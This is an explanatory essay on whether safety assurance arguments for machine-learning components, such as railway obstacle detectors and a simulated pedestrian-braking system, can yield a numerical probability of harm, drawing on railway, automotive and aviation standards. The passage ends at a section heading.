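# Whether assurance arguments for machine-learning components can quantify the probability of harm

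## What an assurance argument claims and what a probability of harm is

An assurance case is a documented claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use, together with the argument and evidence for that claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases, and developers now write them for machine-learning components too. A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system, such as an image classifier, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

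Suppose a driverless train uses a camera and trained software to watch the track for people and objects, and the software has passed every check in its assurance case. This example is hypothetical for now. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train maker Alstom write that railways so far use AI only where safety does not depend on it. Even with a long assurance case, the developer may well be unable to say how likely the train is to hit someone. Safety engineers disagree about whether an assurance case could ever provide that probability, and some of the disagreement comes from terms that people use loosely.

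### What the file contains

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim, and the reasoning as a whole is the assurance argument. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) adds assumptions, without which a step in the reasoning fails. For the camera, the top claim might be that the train is acceptably safe on a given line, and a lower claim might be that the software detects people on the track in daylight and in rain. An assumption would be that the test images look like those the camera will capture. Daylight and rain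 are part of the operating domain, the conditions in which the railway intends to use the system.

Much of an assurance argument for a learned component deals with AI safety concerns. These are underlying AI-specific problems that may make a system less safe, such as wrong labels in the training data or a lack of robustness (a small change in the image flips the output). The developer lists the concerns, says what the team did about each one and cites the evidence.

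Assurance arguments often depend on the word "sufficient", which has no numerical value unless someone supplies one. Wolny and colleagues report an objection by Kläs and others to AMLAS, a popular method for building safety arguments about machine-learning components. A claim of sufficient safety breaks down, over many steps, into claims that the training data is of sufficient quality and that the trained model is sufficiently correct. How good the data must be depends on how correct the model has to be, so an assessor cannot judge either claim without the other.

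The usual definition of safety requires something like a number. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), an essay on safety terminology, recounts that the international ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Anyone who claims that a train is acceptably safe in this sense is therefore making a claim about a probability, even if the file contains no figure. This seems the best reason to press the question about the train.

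Harm here means injury to people. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a train moving towards an undetected obstacle. A miss by the camera is not enough to create a hazard, since the train may be standing at a platform. The probability of harm is the chance, per hour, mile or use, that the whole system injures someone. The failure probability covers only the component, and is the chance that it gives a dangerous wrong output on one randomly chosen demand. A demand is an occasion on which the component has to do its job. The failure probability depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. For example, the same detector, if it tends to miss crouching people, has a higher failure probability on a line where maintenance crews work between trains than on a fenced metro.

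### Three statements about one camera

People who discuss the camera may make any of these statements, and they slide easily from one to another:

- The known problems are managed.
- The failure probability is at most *p*.
- We are *c* confident of that.

Managing the known problems does not determine the failure probability. A team may have dealt with every concern on its list while the camera still misses one person in fifty, because the list omitted a problem or because the team reduced a problem without eliminating it. Conversely, the failure probability can be tiny even if the team has done nothing about a specially printed sticker that reliably fools the software, as long as nobody puts up such stickers on that line.

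Confidence is how strongly someone believes a claim, or how strongly the statistics support it, and it is separate from the probability stated in the claim. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *c* is 95%, the 1 in 1,000 describes the camera on this line and the 95% describes the state of the evidence. More testing can raise the 95% without changing the camera. Retraining the software can change the failure probability and invalidate part of the old evidence. The 95% also doesn't indicate how bad the camera is if the claim is false, since the true figure might be 1 in 900 or 1 in 9. Confidence can also apply to a claim that contains no *p*, as when an assessor is 95% sure that the team has dealt with every known problem on its list.

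### Random faults, systematic faults and integrity levels

A random hardware fault occurs when a part breaks unpredictably through wear, heat or corrosion. Engineers can watch thousands of identical relays, count the failures and calculate a rate per hour. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design or code. It is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and replacing a program with another copy does not remove them.

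Safety standards set quantitative targets for whole safety functions. A target is the highest failure probability or hazard rate that a regulator or operator accepts. A safety function, such as keeping a train below its permitted speed, usually depends on sensors, electronics, software and brakes. Railways express the target as a tolerable hazard rate and group these rates into safety integrity levels, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give as follows.

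| Safety integrity level | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and per function |
|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

In their Copenhagen Metro example, speed control and the interlocking (the logic that keeps trains off conflicting routes) are at level 4, and door management is at level 3. They describe level 4 as one failure in 100,000 years. That is close to the strict end of the band, which is one failure in 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. The loose end is one failure in about 11,400 years.

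They then compare these rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and conclude that the models fall short. The conclusion is probably right, but the two figures are in different units. An accuracy of 99% means one wrong output in a hundred inputs, while a tolerable hazard rate counts dangerous failures of a function per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so at 99% accuracy the model gets 360 of them wrong. The accuracy is the same whether nearly all of those errors are false alarms and slips that the next image corrects, or include missing the same person in every image until the train arrives.

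Standards assign integrity levels to software differently. A design mistake has no wear-out rate that engineers could look up or measure on a bench, so the standards have traditionally tied each level to a set of development methods, with more demanding methods for stricter levels. iTeh's *Railway Applications* reproduces part of an April 2026 draft amendment that explains this reasoning for EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. Developers break system requirements down into software requirements, then into an architecture, then into components, and verify their work at each stage. The software's integrity depends largely on this traceable breakdown. Software is therefore called "level 4" because somebody developed it by the level 4 methods, without anyone having observed a failure rate of one in 10⁹ hours.

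Machine learning breaks the descent, because nobody can trace a system requirement down to particular weights in a network. The draft lists four challenges for which, in its drafters' judgement, neither existing techniques nor those under development offer a confident solution:

- obtaining training data that are complete and accurate enough;
- verifying trained software whose structure no one can analyse;
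- checking that the software has learned the correct function;
- coping with adversarial attacks and with missing causality.

The passage on training data calls for enough cases to make it "sufficiently unlikely" that a situation missing from the data will occur in practice. This is a probability requirement in a process standard, but it has no figure. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution, likewise finds a gap between the methods behind AI and those that conventional safety standards recommend. It says developers will have to fill this gap with alternative safety arguments.

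A missed pedestrian is hard to classify as one kind of fault. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024), lists "output insufficiencies" separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. Zhao similarly says that a vehicle's perception system can create a safety risk without any random hardware fault, because its performance has limits. A trained network with fixed weights ordinarily gives the same output for the same image, so in that respect its errors resemble design faults. The randomness comes from the images, because weather, clothing and posture vary from one demand to the next. The network misses the pedestrian on some fraction of demands, and that fraction is the failure probability.

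Conventional software also has a failure probability in this sense. But programmers hope to remove every fault they find, whereas nobody expects an image classifier to be right about every image. This makes it hard to ignore how often a learned component is wrong.

### From a missed obstacle to an injury

The following chain uses invented numbers. An obstacle is on the track ahead of the train once in 10,000 hours of running. The camera misses one obstacle in 1,000. Other parts of the system catch nine of every ten misses: a laser scanner, say, which would be a second channel, meaning one of several parallel parts that perform the same safety function. Half of the collisions that remain injure someone. Then

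10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ injuries per hour,

counting each injurious collision as one injury. That is one in 200 million hours. A single train running without a pause would take about 23,000 years to get there. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each in service for 5,000 hours a year, would take 40.

The result, 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, is a rate of injuries, and the level 4 band limits the rate of hazards. The two cannot be compared, even though the number falls within the band. The hazard is the train moving towards an undetected obstacle. Its rate is the product without the last factor, 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is the boundary between levels 4 and 3.

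Evidence about the camera software helps estimate only one of the four factors, the miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and that estimate is reliable only if the test obstacles resemble those on the line. The frequency of obstacles comes from the line's own records. The share of misses that the scanner catches depends on the scanner and on whether the conditions that make the camera miss obstacles also make the scanner miss them. The last factor comes from impact speeds and accident statistics.

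Wolny and colleagues name the likelihood of safety-critical situations as a typical uncertainty about the setting in which a system works. It can outweigh all the other uncertainties. If the train is moved to a line through a town, where obstacles appear once in 1,000 hours, the injury rate rises tenfold even though the camera's miss rate stays at 1 in 1,000. To offset that increase by improving the camera, the developer would have to cut the miss rate to 1 in 10,000. The chain also covers only one hazard. If the camera mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle, the train can brake hard and throw standing passengers to the floor. The probability of harm for the train has to include that path and any others.

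### Standards as of October 2026

No settled standard closes the gap. The general document is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, which was published in January 2024 and is still current. It describes risk factors and methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. Its follow-up, TS 22440, is unfinished. Part 1 is meant to provide requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry. Part 3, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The motive for new work, according to a proposal that BSI put out for comment, is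 that the existing cross-industry standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 has been available since December 2024, and ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. Two earlier revision projects produced no new edition. On 7 October 2026, ISO added two parts of what looks like a successor to its work programme, this time planned as a full International Standard. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles* covers definitions and concepts, and ISO intends Part 2 to set general requirements and a safety lifecycle. Their scopes use only the term "AI errors", whereas the 2024 document separates three kinds, so the vocabulary may change again.

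The draft railway amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements. In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish ED-324/ARP6983, their guidelines for machine learning in aircraft systems, in June 2026. The published scopes of the general and automotive documents do not mention a numerical failure target for a learned component.

### Four views

Engineers and researchers have taken four positions on whether the file is enough to answer the question about the train. The first, taken in a study of a driverless train, is that the argument shows that the developers have found and managed the known problems but gives no probability. The second is that a component can have its own quantitative target, and developers can show that the component meets it. The third is that an assessor can turn justified confidence in an argument into a bound on the probability of failure.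 The fourth is that the probability is a property of the whole system in its setting. According to Zhao, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby hold a similar position and would judge the deployed system, placing as little trust as possible in the learned part.

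## The view that the argument shows known problems are managed and gives no probability

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest statement of this view. The paper proposes a way to show that a developer has dealt with the known weaknesses of a machine-learning component, and illustrates it on a driverless regional train. The five engineers who wrote it had no obvious reason to understate what their own method can do. Four of them worked at Siemens, which builds trains.

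The train example comes from safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless trains that run on open lines rather than sealed-off metros. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) write that the project aims to produce a safety argument for the train's AI-based obstacle detection. They also write that the general problem of assuring a driverless system on open lines remains unsolved.

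### How the Landscape method works

The method has four elements:

- a list of the AI safety concerns that matter for the application;
- metrics that measure each concern, and measures that reduce it;
- a model of the AI life cycle, from data collection to operation, which shows when each concern arises;
- verifiable requirements, each of which the component or its developers either meet or fail.

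Safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts first draw up the list of concerns together and remove any that do not apply. A project without synthetic data, for example, can skip the problems of synthetic data. They then break each remaining concern into goals specific to the application. "Lack of robustness" is too broad to measure, so they might replace it with a narrower goal such as robustness to fog. From each goal they derive one or more requirements. Finally, they apply the metrics, fix what fails and measure again until every requirement passes. The result is a long table that an auditor can filter by concern, life-cycle stage or component.

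Some requirements contain no measurement. For the concern "poor model design choice", Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring at least *n* independent experts to review and approve the reasons for the design, where *n* depends on how critical the application is.

The idea of working from a list predates Schnitzer and colleagues, who take their definition of a concern from *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020). That paper presents nine concerns, compiled at Bosch, about the perception software of automated vehicles, and matches them with ten kinds of countermeasure. They include training data that poorly approximate the real world, a world that changes after training, unreliable confidence outputs, and test data too similar to the training data.

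Willers and colleagues also explain how a concern turns into a wrong output. Suppose a developer has collected too few pictures of snow. The detector is then weak on snow, but nothing goes wrong until snow falls on the line, when the detector may lose the track. The developer can list this concern and collect more pictures of snow without knowing how often it snows, but needs to know that to work out the failure probability.

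### The track detector

The component in the train study does a narrower job than the camera software in the earlier examples. It receives an image and marks every pixel as track or not track. Finding obstacles is a separate task within the same train. Schnitzer and colleagues work through three concerns, and their goals and requirements come to this:

| Concern | Goal | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
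| Wrong labels | A sound labelling process | Labelling follows quality guidelines, and the labellers pass a test on them |
| Wrong labels | Known label accuracy and known effect of errors | An inspector reviews more than *x*% of the labels; wrong labels change performance by at most ε₁ |
| Wrong labels | Automatic detection of errors | Staff correct or remove every image whose label-quality score is below *v*₁ |
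| Synthetic data | Similar performance on real and synthetic images | The difference is at most ε₂ |
| Synthetic data | Similar internal response to both | The distance between the two patterns of network activity is at most ε₃ |
| Lack of robustness | Deliberate attacks are irrelevant here | Experts approve a written argument to that effect |
| Lack of robustness | Robustness to natural conditions | Performance under each condition *i* is at least *v*ᵢ |
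| Lack of robustness | No unknown weaknesses | Performance on specially sought-out images is at least *v*₂ |

The detector learns from whatever the labellers drew, so if one labeller marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track structure, it learns from contradictory examples. Schnitzer and colleagues worry most about systematic labelling errors, since neural networks cope fairly well with random ones. To find out how much errors matter, they would train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on labels with deliberate errors, then test both on the same accurately labelled images. They acknowledge that the result applies to the network on the train only if the developers trained that network in the same way.

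"Performance" here means intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's mask and the correct mask, divided by the total area they cover together. If each mask covers 10,000 pixels and they share 9,000, the score is 9,000 / 11,000, or about 0.82. The requirements use the average over many images. An average of 0.95 can come from twenty images that each score 0.95, or from nineteen perfect images and one in which the detector found none of the track. Missing the track altogether may cause harm, whereas slightly ragged edges probably won't.

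Developers use synthetic images because real pictures of the situations that matter most, such as accidents, are scarce. The performance requirement is meant to show that results on synthetic images carry over to real ones, so it limits only the difference between the two scores. A detector that scored 0.6 on both would pass. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this requirement insufficient by itself because the comparison depends heavily on which images are used, so they also compare how strongly the network's internal units respond to the two kinds of image.

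For robustness, they exclude deliberate attacks because the likelihood of one was judged negligible in the train's risk analysis. They consider natural conditions such as sensor noise, bad light, bad weather, dust or droplets on the lens, and partly hidden objects. Developers would alter real images to imitate each condition and require a minimum score for each, based on its likelihood and severity. They would also search for conditions that nobody had thought of.

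This argument thus uses probability at least twice, in judging that attacks are very unlikely and in judging how likely each kind of bad weather or dirty lens is. Neither judgement includes a figure. Both help determine what is tested and how strictly, and the result is a set of passed tests.

Schnitzer and colleagues leave every threshold in the study as a symbol, with no value for *x*, any ε or any *v*, and they report no measured results for the detector. They also decline to claim that the metrics they list would be enough to show the absence of even these three concerns. "Absence" here means that the remaining weakness is within a limit that somebody accepted, since a detector is always somewhat less robust in fog than in clear air.

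They write that addressing the concerns "does not provide estimations for the system's probability of causing harm". The method strengthens confidence that the developers have managed AI-specific problems effectively, and it is one of several parts that a full assurance case needs. The claim covers only this kind of argument and leaves open whether another part of the case could supply the probability. Anyone who cites the study to show that no assurance argument could do so is going beyond what it claims.

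### AMLAS and the requirements it inherits

The Landscape method starts from what tends to go wrong with AI. AMLAS, the University of York's method, starts from what the surrounding system needs. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Set the scope, by deciding which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component.
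2. Translate those into requirements that a developer can test on a trained model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify the model on data that played no part in its training.
6. Integrate the component into the system and test it there.

Each stage ends with part of an argument, built from a ready-made pattern, and together these parts form the component's safety case. Its top-level claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.

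The top claim of the component's argument includes a probability only if the safety requirement allocated to the component includes one. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as an input, including any targets for acceptable risk. The component's argument rests on the explicit assumption that these requirements are correct, which the system's own safety case has to justify. For example, the top claim contains a failure probability if the requirement allocated to a camera is "miss no more than one person in 100,000", but not if it is "identify people at the crossing in their correct position".

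The translation in stage 2 can produce a requirement that is only indirectly related to harm. In one example from the guidance, the requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing becomes a rule that no box the software draws around a person may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. This is easy to check, and inaccurate boxes are presumably related to injuries in some way, but nobody could work out an injury rate from the rule. Other examples are closer to a rate. For software that screens X-rays for cancer, Hawkins and colleagues expect requirements on the rates of true and false positives.

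The York group has since drawn the distinction more sharply. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write that assuring the safety of a learned component differs from making claims about its reliability or performance, because safety depends on the system, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards. The same reasoning can lead to the view, which some defend, that the probability of harm is a property of the whole system.

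### SMIRK, a case with numbers in it

The train study has no numbers, so a published case that does have them can help test whether the missing thresholds are the only difficulty. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, and released the software along with the safety case. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle.

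Its operating domain is an easy one: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone, for example. Unnecessary braking is also a hazard, and the team judged that it could be fatal.

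The main numerical requirements, with the results from independent verification, were as follows.

| Quantity | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected, within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as checked | 2.3% |

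For the requirement in the last row, Borg and colleagues specify that in 99% of sequences the component shall miss the pedestrian in no more than one of the five images, but they compare the results with a limit of 3%. The component meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit that the specification implies.

These percentages measure how well the component performs on images from the simulator. Five images span half a second, and under the sequence requirement, missing two of the five counts the same as missing all five. None of the figures is a rate per hour of driving or per pedestrian encountered. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could achieve it. They didn't derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

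The anomaly filter illustrates how poorly such figures can indicate harm. Without it, the component missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 m but produced too many false detections to pass. The filter cut false detections to a fourteenth but raised misses about eighteenfold. Whether this trade-off prevents or causes injuries depends on how often a real car would encounter pedestrians and cones, and no requirement covers those rates.

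The extra misses are also spread very unevenly across pedestrians. The verification images contain one adult man, a construction worker, and one adult woman, in business clothes, with about 69,000 images of each. With the filter on, the number of images in which the component missed the pedestrian rose from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the man. SMIRK's failure probability would therefore be much higher near roadworks than on a road where nobody wears work clothes, but its safety case would be the same for both.

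Borg and colleagues also ran the whole system through 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. The component recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two encounters. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had barely slowed when it struck. The system can therefore injure someone even when the learned component makes no error. Two in 25 is not a collision probability, because the team chose the 25 encounters from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions would occur at least once, however rare that pair might be on a road.

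SMIRK suggests that replacing the train study's symbols with numbers would not be enough to produce a probability of harm. The numbers would also have to be of the right kind, and the test cases would have to occur in the right proportions.

### Why the argument stops short of a number

One reason to give no probability is that the faults in question are systematic. Schnitzer and colleagues note that a safety case normally covers both systematic problems and those that engineers model with probabilities, and they focus on the systematic ones because that is where AI brings something new. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a network with a systematic fault still has a failure probability, even if engineers cannot look it up as they might for a relay.

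A better reason is that nobody can fully specify what the component should do. Schnitzer and colleagues call the difference between intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap. Developers do not choose the network's parameters directly, and they cannot list everything that might appear on an open railway line. Estimating a probability requires some account of what the component will encounter and how often. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that, without a good specification of the operating domain, a conservative test would need an impractical number of samples.

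Willers and colleagues make what seems to be the strongest technical point for this view. Test results carry over statistically to real use only if the test data, the training data and the data in real use are independent samples from the same distribution. But a safety engineer wants a test set with many rare and dangerous scenes, and waiting for them to turn up by chance would take an impossible amount of driving. Adding them deliberately makes the test better at finding weaknesses, but the test set then no longer represents ordinary use. A detector that fails on 5% of a collection of fog, glare and half-hidden people may fail on far less than 5% of the scenes on the line, or on more if the collection missed something common. Estimating the failure rate in real use would require a weight for each kind of scene.

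Zeller and colleagues expect developers to update a train's learned components continually, as conditions change or operators notice anomalies. Developers can repeat a labelling procedure or a fog test on each new version, but years of operating experience with the old version are harder to apply to the new one.

Aviation has long made a similar distinction for conventional software. DO-178, the guidance for airborne software, sets a software level according to how serious the effects of a failure would be, with stricter development requirements at the more serious levels. It also states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for that software. An engineer therefore cannot convert compliance with even the strictest level into a number for the aircraft's risk calculation. The precedent has some force here, because a learned component lacks even the traceable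 requirements that airborne software has. If such thorough development implies no failure rate, a set of labelling guidelines could hardly imply one. But the precedent concerns only what a development process implies, so it doesn't rule out obtaining a rate by other means, such as measurement.

### Two detectors with the same file

Two obstacle detectors for the hypothetical train could meet the same requirements even if, on the line where the train will run, one missed 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the other missed 1 in 100,000. Both development teams could have followed the same labelling rules, used the same networks of reviewers, and met the same thresholds for synthetic data, fog, glare and dirty lenses. An assessor who had only the list of requirements and pass results could not tell which detector missed fewer obstacles.

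With the invented figures used earlier for obstacles, the laser scanner and injuries, a fleet of 1,000 trains would injure someone about once in 40 years with the weaker detector and once in 4,000 years with the stronger one. The second figure assumes that the scanner still catches nine in ten of the stronger detector's misses.

The file records measured scores as well as passes, and the stronger detector may well have the higher scores. That would be a reason to prefer it, but average overlaps of 0.97 and 0.95 can't be converted into misses per obstacle, as the track detector's score illustrates. To separate the two detectors, the assessor would need a requirement stated as a miss rate and enough representative obstacles to test it. A file with both would contain a reliability claim, and the assessor would be relying on that claim rather than on the management of known concerns.

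The file in the example is still useful. A detector that loses every obstacle in rain would fail the rain requirement, and the developers would have to fix it. A failed requirement is more informative than a full set of passes. Addressing the concerns probably lowers the failure probability in most projects, but the file gives no way to tell by how much.

### What the list leaves out and who sets the thresholds

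Critics can object that an argument built on known concerns is only as good as the list of concerns, and the lists have grown. Willers and colleagues listed nine concerns in 2020. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), which refined and extended earlier work, lists fourteen in four categories. A developer who had addressed every concern on the 2020 list would still have had gaps when judged by the later one.

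Schnitzer and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their list as extensible, want a mixed team of experts to draw it up for each application, and say that developers should add new concerns as they emerge. They also admit that it is hard to assert that the track detector's list of bad conditions is complete, which is why they include the search for unknown weaknesses. They reply that every assurance case built from the top down risks losing something when a broad concern is split into several narrow goals.

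The replies defend the method fairly and explain how a list improves. They do not show how much is still missing from the list today, and a probability of harm would have to include the missing part. Borg and colleagues report that under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when functions are inadequate but not broken, developers estimate how likely a vehicle is to meet unknown scenarios that lead to hazardous behaviour. A developer who follows the Landscape method would still have to make that estimate.

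A related objection is that people choose the thresholds. Willers and colleagues concede that it "remains an open question" when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, and that in many cases no analysis will yield the threshold at which a component counts as safe. They look to standards bodies to settle on suitable values as experience accumulates. Schnitzer and colleagues say that no general rule exists and leave the choice to a team with expertise in AI, safety and the application. They warn that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence, because it may be unclear how the component's score affects the safety of the whole system. They therefore say the team should discuss the evidence and record in the assurance case why it considers it adequate.

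Recording the reasons helps because an auditor can then challenge them, but it also raises the question of what they could be. Suppose the team sets the minimum score in fog at 0.9. If the members know how often fog occurs and how a lower score affects the chance of losing the track, they have the basis for a probability estimate and could write it down. If they know neither, they seem to have little reason to choose 0.9 over 0.8. The most plausible defence is that they know something in between, for example that fog is common on this line and that losing the track is worse than a ragged edge, so the fog threshold should be strict. Such knowledge can rank risks without measuring them. It may be enough to decide what to fix next, but a regulator with a quantitative target would need more, which is why Kläs and others want the component to have its own probability target.

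## The view that a component can be shown to meet a probability target

A stop-sign recogniser takes an image from a car's camera and reports whether it contains a stop sign. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and two colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, argue that the recogniser's developers can put an upper limit on how often it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car. They say this limit belongs in the assurance case. They still want developers to manage the known problems, but they use that work to support a different claim.

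### Why software can have a failure rate

Safety standards set numerical targets for whole safety functions but not for software, whose faults are systematic. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sets a target failure rate for functions that run continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a target failure probability for functions that act on demand, such as a manual shutdown.

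Kläs and colleagues reply that any remaining software faults still contribute to failures of the whole function, so engineers should try to estimate how often inputs activate them. They argue that the case for doing so is stronger for learned components because these are likely to retain faults and because sophisticated techniques exist for estimating how often those faults become active.

The same reasoning works for ordinary programs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft's terrain warning that sounds too late for some combination of altitude, descent rate and closeness to the ground. A tester who finds the combination has shown that the warning can fail, but not whether it fails too often. To estimate how often it fails, the tester can run the program on randomly sampled inputs, count the failures and allow for chance. Three failures in 1,000 runs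 suggest a rate of 0.003, but if the true rate were 0.001, three or more failures would still occur in about 8% of such tests.

### Learned models as statistical models

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of learning. Braband works for Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. They regard training a neural network as an elaborate version of drawing a line through points on a graph, and think that whatever can go wrong with the line can go wrong with the network. They illustrate this with four small data sets that the statistician F. J. Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual statistics agree for all four to at least two decimal places, so nobody could tell the sets apart from the statistics alone, but a straight line describes only one of them well. In the second, the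 points follow a curve. In the third, a single outlier pulls the line away from the other points, and in the fourth, a single extreme point determines the slope.

The fitted line also depends on which points were sampled, as do a network's parameters. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the network's decisions have a probability of error, and that an assessor should count it towards the system's allowance for dangerous random failures. IEC 61508 requires predictable behaviour, which they interpret as statistical predictability for a learned model.

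Braband and Schäbe give the example of a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. It labels an object right if the measurement exceeds a threshold. Suppose the dangerous error is to call a left object right. If the measurements of left objects follow a bell curve with a known mean and spread, the probability of this error, α, is the share of the curve above the threshold. In practice, developers estimate the mean and spread from a sample, so Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with the least favourable value in its confidence interval. They write γ for the probability that the true value is worse than that. The total probability they assign to the dangerous error is α + 2γ, presumably with one γ for the mean and one for the spread.

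An on-demand function at safety integrity level 1 may fail with probability at most 0.1. Braband and Schäbe assign half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm. They derive α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125 from the algorithm's 0.05.

This sum adds doubt about the evidence to a frequency of failure. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that it requires a Bayesian reading, in which γ is the probability that the true value lies outside its interval. The sum then makes sense as a worst case, where the classifier always fails if either bound is wrong. But strict targets become very hard to meet. At level 4 they give the limit as 0.0001, so 99.99% confidence in a single bound would use up the whole limit even if the classifier made no errors. Kläs and colleagues avoid this by keeping the limit on the miss rate separate from the confidence in it. Their version is easier to meet, but a regulator has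 to set two numbers.

Braband and Schäbe are also less sure that anyone can demonstrate the probability. They call their example academic because it assumes the shape of the curves is known. They end with an open challenge to find checkable assumptions that would support a safety argument for a classifier when all that is given is a set of points on a plane, sorted into two classes by an unknown rule. If no such assumptions exist, they write, at least some classes of AI algorithms cannot have a safety-related use. Until someone solves the problem, they recommend using AI where its failures have no critical consequences, or having a simpler conventional system check every dangerous decision.

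### What ISO 21448 asks for

For cars, a natural source for a probability target is ISO 21448, the standard on functions that are inadequate but not broken, which ISO published in June 2022 and has since marked for revision. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed the standard's binding clauses on assessing risk and found none that requires risk to be quantified. The standard permits qualitative acceptance criteria, though it heavily promotes quantitative ones. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) also describes both kinds as acceptable.

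An acceptance criterion defines what level of risk is reasonable. Developers can derive one from several principles. Under a positive risk balance, for example, the new system must prevent more harm than it causes. Under minimum endogenous mortality, it must not significantly increase the existing death rate.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace how the standard's annexes set a limit on how often automatic emergency braking may activate needlessly. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, so the limit is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which developers can calculate from traffic statistics. This is cautious in one respect, since most needless braking does not end in a collision.

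A less cautious version works back from an accepted rate of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society accepts one injury from needless braking in 10 million km. In one case in ten there is another car close behind, in half of those cases its driver cannot avoid a collision, and one collision in five injures someone. The acceptable rate of needless braking is then

10⁻⁷ per km ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁵ per km,

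or once in 100,000 km. To show this with 95% confidence, a test fleet would have to drive about 300,000 km without a single such event.

Putze and colleagues find serious flaws in this calculation. It covers only one kind of hazardous behaviour, but several kinds can lead to the same injury, and their contributions add up. It also takes the three conditional probabilities from field data, as if they were the same for every system. But a driving system that works only behind another vehicle spends more time behind trucks, so it meets more of the hazards they create. Putze and colleagues propose summing over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event, using probabilities that the developers justify for their own system.

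The result is a limit for the car, but the recogniser needs its own. Kläs and colleagues make the large assumption that a target for the whole safety function exists and that engineers can derive the recogniser's share by traditional methods such as fault trees. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) criticises an earlier proposal for suggesting that suitable targets could be set but not explaining how.

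### Two branches of one assurance case

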